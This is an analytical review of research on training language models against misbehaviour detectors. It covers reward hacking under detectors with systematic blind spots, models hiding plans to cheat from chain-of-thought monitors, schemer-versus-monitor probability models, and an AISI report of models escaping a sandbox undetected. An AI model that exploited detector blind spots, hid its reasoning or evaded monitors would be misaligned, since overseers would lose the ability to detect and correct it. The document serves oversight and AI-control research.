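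*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored documents with a classifier, removed those above a threshold and trained new models from scratch, repeating the process at several thresholds. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool to keep the amount of training data equal.

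At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the accuracy above chance. The models scored so little above chance without filtering that the test had limited room to show a larger effect. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in harmless science, general knowledge, code, prose or maths. Across the thresholds, filtering didn't seem to harm any of these abilities except perhaps maths, where the results were noisy.

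Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test scores can be misleading. Their most accurate classifier in testing was a prompted language model, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96. When they added it as a second step to a classifier that needed less compute, the resulting filter did not reduce hazardous knowledge. They suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real pretraining text.

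Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, varied the threshold over a much wider range. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering set medical learning back as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute, while document filtering was equivalent to a 30-fold cut.

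When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. But a poor classifier can still make a useful filter if the developer lowers its threshold far enough. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much of the other text, and a large enough model can learn what it needs from the rest. Models trained this way performed somewhat worse on everything.

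In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately accepted false alarms to avoid misses. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. In the data for the final stage of training, a classifier that reviewed the flagged documents would have kept nearly half of them. Even so, the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the missing knowledge.

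False alarms matter less when filtering documents than in reinforcement learning. A developer with plenty of text can easily replace a dropped document with another from the same pool, while replacing a dropped rollout means generating and scoring a new answer.

Pretraining also has an equivalent of a penalty, called suppression, in which the developer trains the model against unwanted text. *DETER* (2026) combined suppression with filtering in small models, again using medical text. In one model of 113 million parameters, the combination gave a much better trade-off with general performance than suppression alone. The paper used different thresholds to choose which documents to drop and which to train against, since the best text for one purpose need not be the best for the other. If a detector flags a useful document by mistake, filtering only loses that text, whereas suppression trains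 the model against it.

### Why a fixed dataset can't adapt

A filter on a fixed dataset makes all its mistakes before training begins. If it misses 100 hazardous documents in a million, the training data contains those 100 however long the model trains. The missed documents may have something in common that the model learns, but the model can't add more of them to the dataset. Before training, the developer can inspect a sample, lower the threshold and filter again.

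In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the data for the next training step. If the filter misses one kind of cheat and that cheat receives a high reward, the update makes it more common, and the next batch contains more examples that the filter misses. Cundy and Gleave gave much the same explanation for the difference between their DPO and GRPO policies.

The distinction is less clear when developers collect new fine-tuning data from the model they are training. Each round of filtering then acts like a very large reinforcement learning step, because the model learns from the cheats the filter missed and then writes the next dataset. People who want to influence a model could likewise write documents designed to pass a known filter.

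Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. A policy trained on a clean dataset can also still discover a cheat on its own. In *Countdown-Code*, two of eight models did so during reinforcement learning, without any fine-tuning on o4-mini's examples.

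## Random misses and systematic misses

A policy that generates its own training data can shift towards answers that the detector misses, but only if those answers have something in common. Training with two detectors that have the same true positive rate can therefore produce very different policies.

### Same error rates, different incentives

The two detectors in the earlier example each catch 90 percent of cheats. One misses a random tenth of them, and the other always misses one of ten kinds of cheat, which are equally common at first. The table shows the average reward for each kind of answer under the coding task's rewards, assuming that both detectors flag 10 percent of honest answers, the penalty is the standard 3.0 points, and the policy solves 35 percent of the problems.

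| Answer | Random misses | Systematic misses |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Cheat of the first nine kinds | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cheat of the tenth kind | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Average cheat at the start | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Every kind of cheat earns less than honest work when misses are random. When they are systematic, the average cheat at first earns just as little, but the tenth kind earns almost three times as much as honest work. As the policy shifts to the tenth kind, the average reward for cheating rises. It passes 1.25 once that kind makes up a quarter of the cheating, when the TPR has fallen to 0.75.

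The lie-detector sweep followed the pattern expected from systematic misses. If the misses had been random, lying would have reduced the policies' expected reward once the true positive rate (TPR) exceeded one third, but they kept lying up to a TPR of about three quarters.

### Simulated detectors and real ones

Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with purely random errors by flipping 10, 30 or 50 percent of the environment's true labels, so the errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. The next table compares these detectors with the standard coding probe and the Qwen3 235B judge. The last column gives the average reward for cheating minus the average reward for honest work, calculated with the break-even rule at a solve rate of 35 percent.

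| Detector | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | J | Advantage of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| Simulated | 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.75 |
| Simulated | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +1.95 |
| Probe | 76% | 0.51 | 0.096 | 0.41 | +0.71 |
| Judge | 86% | 0.67 | 0.035 | 0.64 | +0.04 |

In training, the simulated detectors with accuracies of 70 and 90 percent did at least as well as the probe and the judge at suppressing cheating and at raising the share of problems solved. The 90 percent version has the highest J in the table, so its result is unsurprising. But the 70 percent version was less accurate than either real detector, and by the break-even rule it should have left the model much more to gain from cheating than the judge did.

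The simulated detector's false alarms may explain part of this result. Penalizing 30 percent of honest answers at random adds noise to the reward, so the policy learns everything more slowly, including how to cheat. A cleaner test would have given the simulated detector the same TPR and FPR as the real one. Wong and colleagues take the result as evidence that robustness and uncorrelated errors predict a detector's success in training better than its accuracy before training does.

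### Judges and probes under training

Wong and colleagues' experiments with judges support that reading. They trained policies against four judges, all with the same prompt. Two of the judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, performed almost identically on the test set, with TPRs of 67.0 and 67.3 percent and FPRs of 4.2 and 3.5 percent. After training, policies penalized by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, while those penalized by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7 percent, barely more than before training.

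More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, and their policies cheated less. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only four judges, and Wong and colleagues call for more tests. Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen3 235B as a judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

Judges that were not used in training also lost accuracy. In three runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. When the three other judges scored the same policies' answers, their accuracy fell by 34, 33 and 30 percent. The uncertainty is large (for GLM 5.1, the interval runs from 12 to 48 percent), and stronger judges or a better prompt might have stayed accurate. Still, the judges evidently shared some blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, so adding more judges may do less to remove systematic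 misses than one would expect from their number.

Training a probe on cheats that policies actually wrote can avoid some blind spots. To train the coding probe for this cheat, Wong and colleagues let three unmonitored runs learn to cheat, then collected the resulting policies' answers to about 700 problems kept out of the main training set. This is practical only if a developer can accept a few failed runs and label the cheating in them. The probe also covers only the loophole exploited in those runs, and it doesn't prevent drift in new runs.

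In the ordinary probe runs, cheating spread in cases the probe already missed, and representation drift began later. Someone who tested only the final model would find both the original blind spots and the drift, and couldn't tell which had allowed the cheating to spread.

This order probably arises because the policy already produces some cheats that the probe misses, so training only has to make them more common. Once most answers are cheats that pass the tests, their rewards differ mainly by whether the probe flags them, and training then favours anything that lowers the probe's score.

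### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier so they could fully control the pattern of errors. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The verifier gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, except where a planted miss made it accept a wrong answer or a planted false alarm made it reject a right one. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with each type of error.

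| Planted error | Qwen, accuracy after training | OLMo, accuracy after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% | |
| Random misses, 50% | 82% | 87% | Delay |
| Random false alarms, 50% | 84% | 80% | Delay |
| False alarms on a common answer format | 85% | 93% | Delay |
| Misses when the answer is within 10% of the right one | 69% | 54% | Plateau |
| Misses when the answer contains "Certainly" | 64% | 54% | Plateau |
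| Misses when the answer contains "python" | 1% | 2% | Collapse |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo still finished well behind when half of its right answers received no reward. Systematic false alarms did little lasting harm because the policy could earn more reward by avoiding them. For example, when the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen eventually learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered.

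Systematic misses did far more damage than random ones. When the verifier accepted nearly right answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100 percent within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from.

The two words led to different outcomes because they came with different ways of answering. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put it in front of mostly correct working, while those rewarded for "python" adopted a style of answer that gave arbitrary results. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, which is the advantage calculated from a perfect verifier, averaged over the answers that contain the word. A positive value means that answers with the word are, on average, better than the others in their groups.

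They then repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. Four of them show how the outcome depends on both the conditional advantage and how often the phrase appears before training:

| Phrase the verifier always accepts | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
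| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but one destroyed the policy while the other, which was half as common at the start, did no visible harm. The policy probably learned to solve the problems before the rarer phrase could spread, after which a wrong answer containing it no longer scored higher than the rest of its group.

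Egashira and colleagues argue that neither the overall error rate nor Youden's J predicts such results. In one test, they halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those slightly above the right answer or only those slightly below it. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start and had a higher J, but the policies ended up worse, particularly OLMo, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided range.

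The collapse with "python" also conflicts with the theory of random errors, which predicts that wrong answers can't become dominant unless J is negative. This verifier never rejected a right answer, so its FPR was zero and J couldn't be negative. But J averages over all wrong answers, and here some received full reward while others received none. The policy could also use the rewarded style on every problem, whereas it had to work out each right answer separately.

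The damage shrank when the planted misses happened less consistently. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the policies didn't exploit the error, and training was close to normal. This is encouraging for someone choosing a threshold, because lowering it might protect training even if the detector then catches only half of the answers in a blind spot, as long as the policy can get more reward by doing the task properly.

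These are artificial errors in one simple task, but the same pattern of outcomes appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Natural errors in test suites

Systematic errors can also be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests, and the same wrong program passes every time. A later project added about 105 tests per problem. The study compared policies rewarded for passing the original tests with policies rewarded for passing the extra ones, and kept everything else the same. It was preregistered, meaning that its main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them were fixed before the data existed.

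The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five seeds per group. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. But on held-out problems, the policies trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the maximum tolerable loss of 1.5 points set in advance.

An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones found real bugs in 47.6 percent, with an interval of 36 to 61 percent. In many of the other cases, the extra tests were at fault. Buggy programs were therefore rewarded throughout training, but the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow.

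Training seems mostly to have rewarded mistakes that the models already made. The wrong programs appeared in the first training steps, and untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output when researchers filtered their programs with the original tests. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, so the policies hadn't settled on one wrong solution.

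The study was limited to short problems and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the main model family, performance on held-out problems with leaky tests improved slightly less under the original tests, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and didn't replicate cleanly in the other two families.

### Which misses a policy can exploit

The planted errors and the leaky tests were both systematic, so the distinction between random and systematic errors alone doesn't explain the difference in harm. Gupta and Joshi propose that the harm depends on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it.

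A wrong program that passes three weak tests earns reward on one problem but is useless on the next, so a policy would have to learn a separate mistake for each problem to exploit such misses widely. When right and wrong programs in the same group both pass, they also get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones. In contrast, the word "python" earned reward on every problem, so the policy only had to learn one habit. Detectors for lies and cheating are probably closer to the "python" case, because their misses often depend on how an answer is written rather than on the particular problem.

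The policy also has to produce the missed kind of answer for the error to affect training. When Egashira and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the policy never wrote "python" during training, and the error that had destroyed the other two policies had no effect. They also tried accepting every answer within a given length range, using different ranges. The policies had difficulty producing answers within most of these ranges, so training was only delayed, much as it was with random errors.

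Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in language-model judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. The biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit.

The type of model may also matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the literature may underestimate how easily other models turn separate errors into a general habit.

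### What a static test set can promise

A static test set, which is a fixed collection of labelled answers, can show that a detector is too weak. If J is far below the break-even value at every threshold, the average cheat increases expected reward even when the misses are random, and systematic misses make this worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges of 81 percent accuracy or less made a policy perform worse than when it started, while training with judges of 92 percent or more improved it. If the test answers resemble the policy's own, the test set also gives a reasonable estimate of the first false alarms and catches at the chosen threshold.

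A check before training can also locate errors that depend on the prompt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check takes little compute, and it predicted well which problems would leak reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems it marked as leaky, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. The prediction held up partly because the developer chooses the problems, so the model can't switch to leakier ones.

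The policy chooses how to answer, so a TPR measured on other answers may not hold for the policy's own. Suppose a detector always misses one kind of cheat that makes up 1 percent of cheating. A test set with 300 cheating answers would contain about three of that kind, and missing them all would lower the measured TPR by only one percentage point. A policy that samples 256 answers per step and cheats in a tenth of them would write one such answer about every four steps. Over 400 steps, it would have about 100 chances to learn that this kind of cheat earns reward.

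A developer can make better use of the same test set by calculating the TPR separately for each known kind of violation. The threshold can then be set for the kind the detector catches least, as long as that kind still scores higher than most honest answers. The test set still can't be used to measure how well the detector catches kinds of violation that nobody has collected.

Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of success alongside the training reward. Trusted checks can also be used in training itself. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, the policies that had previously plateaued mostly recovered. Preventing the collapse with "python" required the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases, the policies still learned to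 include the accepted word, now alongside correct working, so the flawed verifier kept accepting almost everything they wrote.

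## Whether to train on the detector at all

Training on a detector makes its later readings weaker evidence about the model. Some researchers conclude that a developer with only one good detector shouldn't train on it at any threshold, because training might fix the behaviour but would also compromise the only good way to check whether it had.

Bayes' rule makes the argument concrete. Suppose a detector that played no part in training would flag 90 percent of dishonest models and 10 percent of honest ones. An honest model is then nine times as likely to pass as a dishonest one, so a pass multiplies the odds of honesty by nine:

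odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR).

If training rewards a model for passing the detector, honest and dishonest models may both end up passing almost every time, and the developer then learns almost nothing from a pass. A lower threshold during training may make honesty more likely, as it did in the lie-detector sweep, but the developer can't use the same detector to confirm that the model is honest.

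The argument is weaker when an auditor can catch the evasion by lowering the detector's threshold. Lowering it would have caught much of the evasion in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, where the detector affected only the labels.

### Penalizing visible plans to cheat

Much of the worry about training on a detector goes back to a 2025 OpenAI experiment, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker and colleagues trained a language model on coding tasks in which it could make the tests pass without writing the program they were meant to check. A monitor read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that it planned to cheat, and the model was penalized when the monitor found them. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

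*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that reviews this debate, also reports an objection from Josh Levy. Baker and colleagues let their monitor see the model's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions, so that they could study the effect on the reasoning alone. Levy argues that this made hiding the intention to cheat the easiest way to gain reward, because the model could still cheat in full. With a monitor that read everything, solving the problem honestly might have been easier. In a later Anthropic experiment, a model trained against an output monitor and a reasoning monitor together couldn't use its reasoning to get past both.

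Kaufmann and colleagues generalized the point in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They split the reward into one part that depends on the model's output and another that depends on its chain of thought. The parts conflict if cheating earns reward and writing about cheating loses it. Training on conflicting parts made the chain of thought less useful to a monitor, and the model had difficulty optimizing them. Their framework predicts that the chain of thought stays as useful to a monitor when the parts are unrelated, and becomes more useful when both favour the same behaviour.

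This fits the break-even rule. If training penalizes only visible plans to cheat, a model that hides its plans still gains as much from cheating as before. Penalizing the cheating itself can remove that gain if the detector is good enough.

The drift that Wong and colleagues later found in their probe runs shows that the problem isn't confined to written reasoning. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that substantially restored the usefulness of the chain of thought in models that had lost it, including some trained under direct pressure from a monitor. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade. A developer who has already trained against a monitor may therefore be able to repair some of the damage.

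### Aligned models, weak schemers and strong schemers

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* turns the dispute into a calculation. It assigns probabilities to three possible outcomes: A for an aligned model, W for a weak schemer (which the monitor catches at least some of the time), and S for a strong schemer (which evades the monitor).

Suppose that training against the monitor removes every weak schemer and does nothing else. The remaining probability is then divided between the other two groups in their original proportions, and the chance of a strong schemer becomes

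S / (A + S).

In the post's example, W is about 0.6, S is at most 0.1 and A is at least 0.3. At the limits of those ranges, training on the detector raises the chance of an aligned model from 30 to 75 percent and the chance of a strong schemer from 10 to 25 percent, so a developer who mostly fears strong schemers shouldn't train on it.

The training might also generalize, so that more of the would-be schemers become aligned. The post measures this with a coefficient, R, which is the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training divided by the same ratio without it. The chance of a strong schemer after training is then

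S / (R × A + S).

This is no higher than S only if R × A + S is at least 1. Since A, W and S add up to 1, the condition becomes

R ≥ 1 + W / A.

For the example, R has to be at least 3.

| R | Aligned after training | Strong schemer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% |

So training can favour aligned models two to one and still leave the developer with a greater chance of a schemer that nobody can detect. The condition also gets harder to meet as W grows, because the more models the monitor catches, the more of them training could turn into strong schemers. According to the post, though, many flags from a single version of the model are less alarming than flags from many separately trained versions.

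The post doesn't discuss thresholds, and its formula has no term for false alarms, but the formula can be used to estimate the other effects of lowering a threshold. Suppose the more sensitive monitor catches half of the schemers previously counted as strong, so that W is 0.65 and S is 0.05. With R equal to 1, training now leaves a 14 percent chance of a strong schemer instead of 25 percent. The R needed to justify training rises slightly, to about 3.2, because the monitor would also be more useful if the developer left it out of training. A more sensitive detector works better both in training and outside it, so sensitivity alone doesn't settle whether to train on it.

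Nobody knows how to measure R with any confidence. The post suggests building several monitors that seem to fail independently, training against some, and evaluating the model with the rest. Even then, the result might not hold for kinds of scheming that none of the monitors covers.

One commenter accepts the framework but has a very strong presumption against using it to justify training, and would by default keep monitors as far from training as possible. The commenter argues that training against the monitor destroys a measuring device, and that developers don't have enough independent ones to replace it. Without those, nobody can estimate R either. Companies also have an incentive to claim success, and their claims are much harder to disprove once the most obvious measure has stopped working.

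The author replied that this isn't always practical, or even correct. Some unwanted behaviour, such as sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), happens often and does little harm each time. Developers learn little from seeing the same failure repeatedly, and removing it would let people rely on the model more, including for safety research. For such behaviour, the author thinks it is reasonable to review the model's work afterwards and train on the examples the monitor finds.

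### The detector as a final check

A developer can also act on a detector's result without training on it. MacDermott proposes this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). The developer trains a model and runs the detector once at the end. If the detector flags the model, the developer discards it and tries again with a different training method.

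In MacDermott's example, 90 percent of training runs produce a misaligned model. A test for misalignment passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones, but a small change to a failing model's parameters is enough to make it pass. If the developer adds the test to the training objective, training will probably make that small change to misaligned models, and the chance of ending up with an aligned model stays at about 10 percent. If the developer runs the test only after training, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of 100 runs, so an accepted model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

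The developer discards a rejected model, and nothing about it carries over to the next attempt unless the developer puts it there. A penalized model stays in training, and the next update moves it towards whatever scores better. Penalizing also involves much more feedback from the detector. MacDermott's developer needs between five and six runs on average to get a pass, with one verdict per run, while a single coding run by Wong and colleagues used about 100,000 verdicts, one for each answer.

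MacDermott grants that real developers use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next training method, rather than just drawing methods at random. This reintroduces some optimization pressure. Machine-learning practice suggests that this causes much less overfitting than training on the score directly.

The threshold has a different effect in this use. The next table keeps MacDermott's base rate of 10 percent and adds two invented settings of the same detector. The rates apply to whole models, not single answers.

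| TPR | FPR | J | Chance that an accepted model is aligned | Training runs per accepted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 85% | 17 |

The first and last rows have the same J, but the sensitive setting is far safer. The relevant quantity here is the ratio (1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR), which keeps rising as misses become rare. False alarms only cause runs to be discarded, and they can't teach a model to change its behaviour. Discarding runs may still be too expensive. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, considers runs that cost 10 billion dollars each, and at that price the last setting would cost about 170 billion dollars per accepted model. A developer who can restart only the last part of training would pay much less.

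The final check has the same weakness as the scheming framework when R equals 1. A commenter points out that restarting after every detection is close to the perfect filter that framework assumes. In MacDermott's example, misaligned models that can pass the detector make up 9 percent of the original models but half of the accepted ones. The developer is much more likely to get an aligned model, but also much more likely to get a misaligned one that this detector can't catch. Running the same detector on the accepted model again would add little.

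MacDermott's 50 percent also assumes that the attempts are independent. One reader objected that they may well succeed or fail together, because alignment is either easy or hard. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every method works and a 90 percent chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt is then 50 percent likely to be aligned. If the first attempt fails and the second passes, the chance falls to 10 percent, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1 percent. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will eventually accept a model whether or not the methods work, so the overall chance of alignment is the original 10 percent.

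The check also helps less when the test is poor or the base rate is low. MacDermott calculates that if 1 percent of runs produce an aligned model and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2 percent of accepted models are aligned.

The reply disputes that holding the test back is always better. The better choice is the one that gives a model that passes the higher chance of being aligned, and training on the test can raise that chance by making aligned models more common. In MacDermott's example, using the test only as a final check gives a 50 percent chance of alignment. Suppose training on the test raised the share of aligned models to 60 percent but made the test useless, because every model now passed. The developer would still have a 60 percent chance of alignment. If the share rose only to 30 percent, the final check would be better.

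The reply suggests that training on a test is most likely to help early on, when the model is too weak to fool the test and the model's values are still forming. It also recommends running the detector on experimental models to find out which training methods are bad, then dropping those methods, and considers this better than simple rejection.

### The case for using detectors in training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Developers already use the model's behaviour as a stand-in, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be acceptable but training on internals should not. Whether to train on internals depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

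Developers might also be able to define some goals in terms of a model's internals that they can't define in terms of its behaviour. For example, a developer may want the model to do the right thing for the right reason, and not only because it detects that it is being watched. Two models could give identical answers even if only one of them met this goal.

Nanda expects such training to work best when the model has an acceptable alternative to evading the detector. Training tends to find the easiest way to earn reward. If the model can earn reward only by defeating the detector, the detector has to be very robust. If honest work also earns reward, defeating the detector only has to be harder than working honestly. In the coding runs with easier problems, more honest success went with less hacking, which is consistent with this.

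The argument is for research, not for immediate use in the most capable models. Nanda is especially worried by methods that retrain the probe at regular intervals, for instance every 100 steps. Each new probe finds the behaviour again and training pushes the model away from it again, which could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, the developer can probably train a fresh one afterwards for auditing. A commenter wasn't persuaded that retraining is so much worse, and Nanda lists whether a fresh probe would work as an open question. The same concerns apply to updating a detector during training to keep its error rates steady.

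Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to be worth keeping out of training. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and developers' use of interpretability in safety assessments is still experimental. Spoiling a check that nobody relies on would do less harm than spoiling one that works. Chain-of-thought monitoring is different because people can easily read a model's chain of thought, and monitoring it has clearly been useful.

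Bronson Schoen, who had argued in the comments for keeping a detector out of training, replied that companies would reverse the burden of proof. They would use a method whenever it seemed helpful unless someone had already shown that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily test for this, and that finding out how dangerous these methods are should be a high priority.

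A developer also has to decide what to do about behaviour that the detector catches all the time. Leaving it in place means deploying a model known to misbehave and relying on the detector to stop it every time. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists many responses other than a penalty. The developer can fix the loophole in the task or drop the flagged answers. The developer can also have a language model describe what was wrong in general terms, and then train the policy on the resulting principle. According to the essay, a principle would probably generalize to hidden versions of the same misbehaviour better than a penalty would. The essay is more favourable to training away careless work and reward hacking than to training away scheming, and says that a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

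### Training on one detector and holding out another

A developer can train on some detectors and keep others for evaluation. Schoen's argument suggests training on detectors that monitor the model's actions and holding out those that monitor its chain of thought or activations.

The held-out detector is useful only if it catches what the training detector misses. Even if each catches 90 percent of cheats before training, training could shift the policy entirely to cheats that the training detector misses.

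| Share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses | Second detector's TPR before training | Second detector's TPR after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% |

The second detector scores 90 percent on an ordinary test in every row. To tell the rows apart, the developer has to test it on the cheats that the first detector missed, and then again on the trained policy's own cheats. Overlap like this is common enough to worry about, since judges not used in Wong and colleagues' training runs lost accuracy along with the one that was.

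Detectors of different kinds may overlap less than detectors of the same kind. Nanda points out that a more complex probe might still work after a simple linear one fails, and a probe for one concept might still work after a probe for another fails. The fairly local drift in the coding runs somewhat supports this.

The developer can set separate thresholds for the training detector and the held-out detector. The held-out detector can be much more sensitive, because its false alarms lead only to extra review. But if the developer responds to each bad result by adjusting the training until it improves, the held-out detector gradually becomes part of the training too, though far more slowly than a detector that supplies a reward at every step.

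### Why an untouched detector is worth more now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

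凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can't see reasoning that the model never writes down. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

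AISI also told models to try to escape a sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of trials. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. Those undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all its trials. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

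None of this shows that training on monitors caused the decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes much of it to other causes. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

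If a model's written reasoning reveals less, a developer choosing a detector for training will find the remaining independent checks harder to replace. A probe that still works becomes more useful as an audit, and so does a monitor of the model's actions. Keeping a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working, so the developer has to test it again on each new model.

The same trend could eventually favour the opposite choice. *Should you train against the monitor?* expects safety to depend increasingly on the models' own alignment, and suggests that developers should then gradually start training against their monitors. Its author tentatively estimates a probability of about 35 percent that a developer who could deploy only one model today should choose one trained this way.
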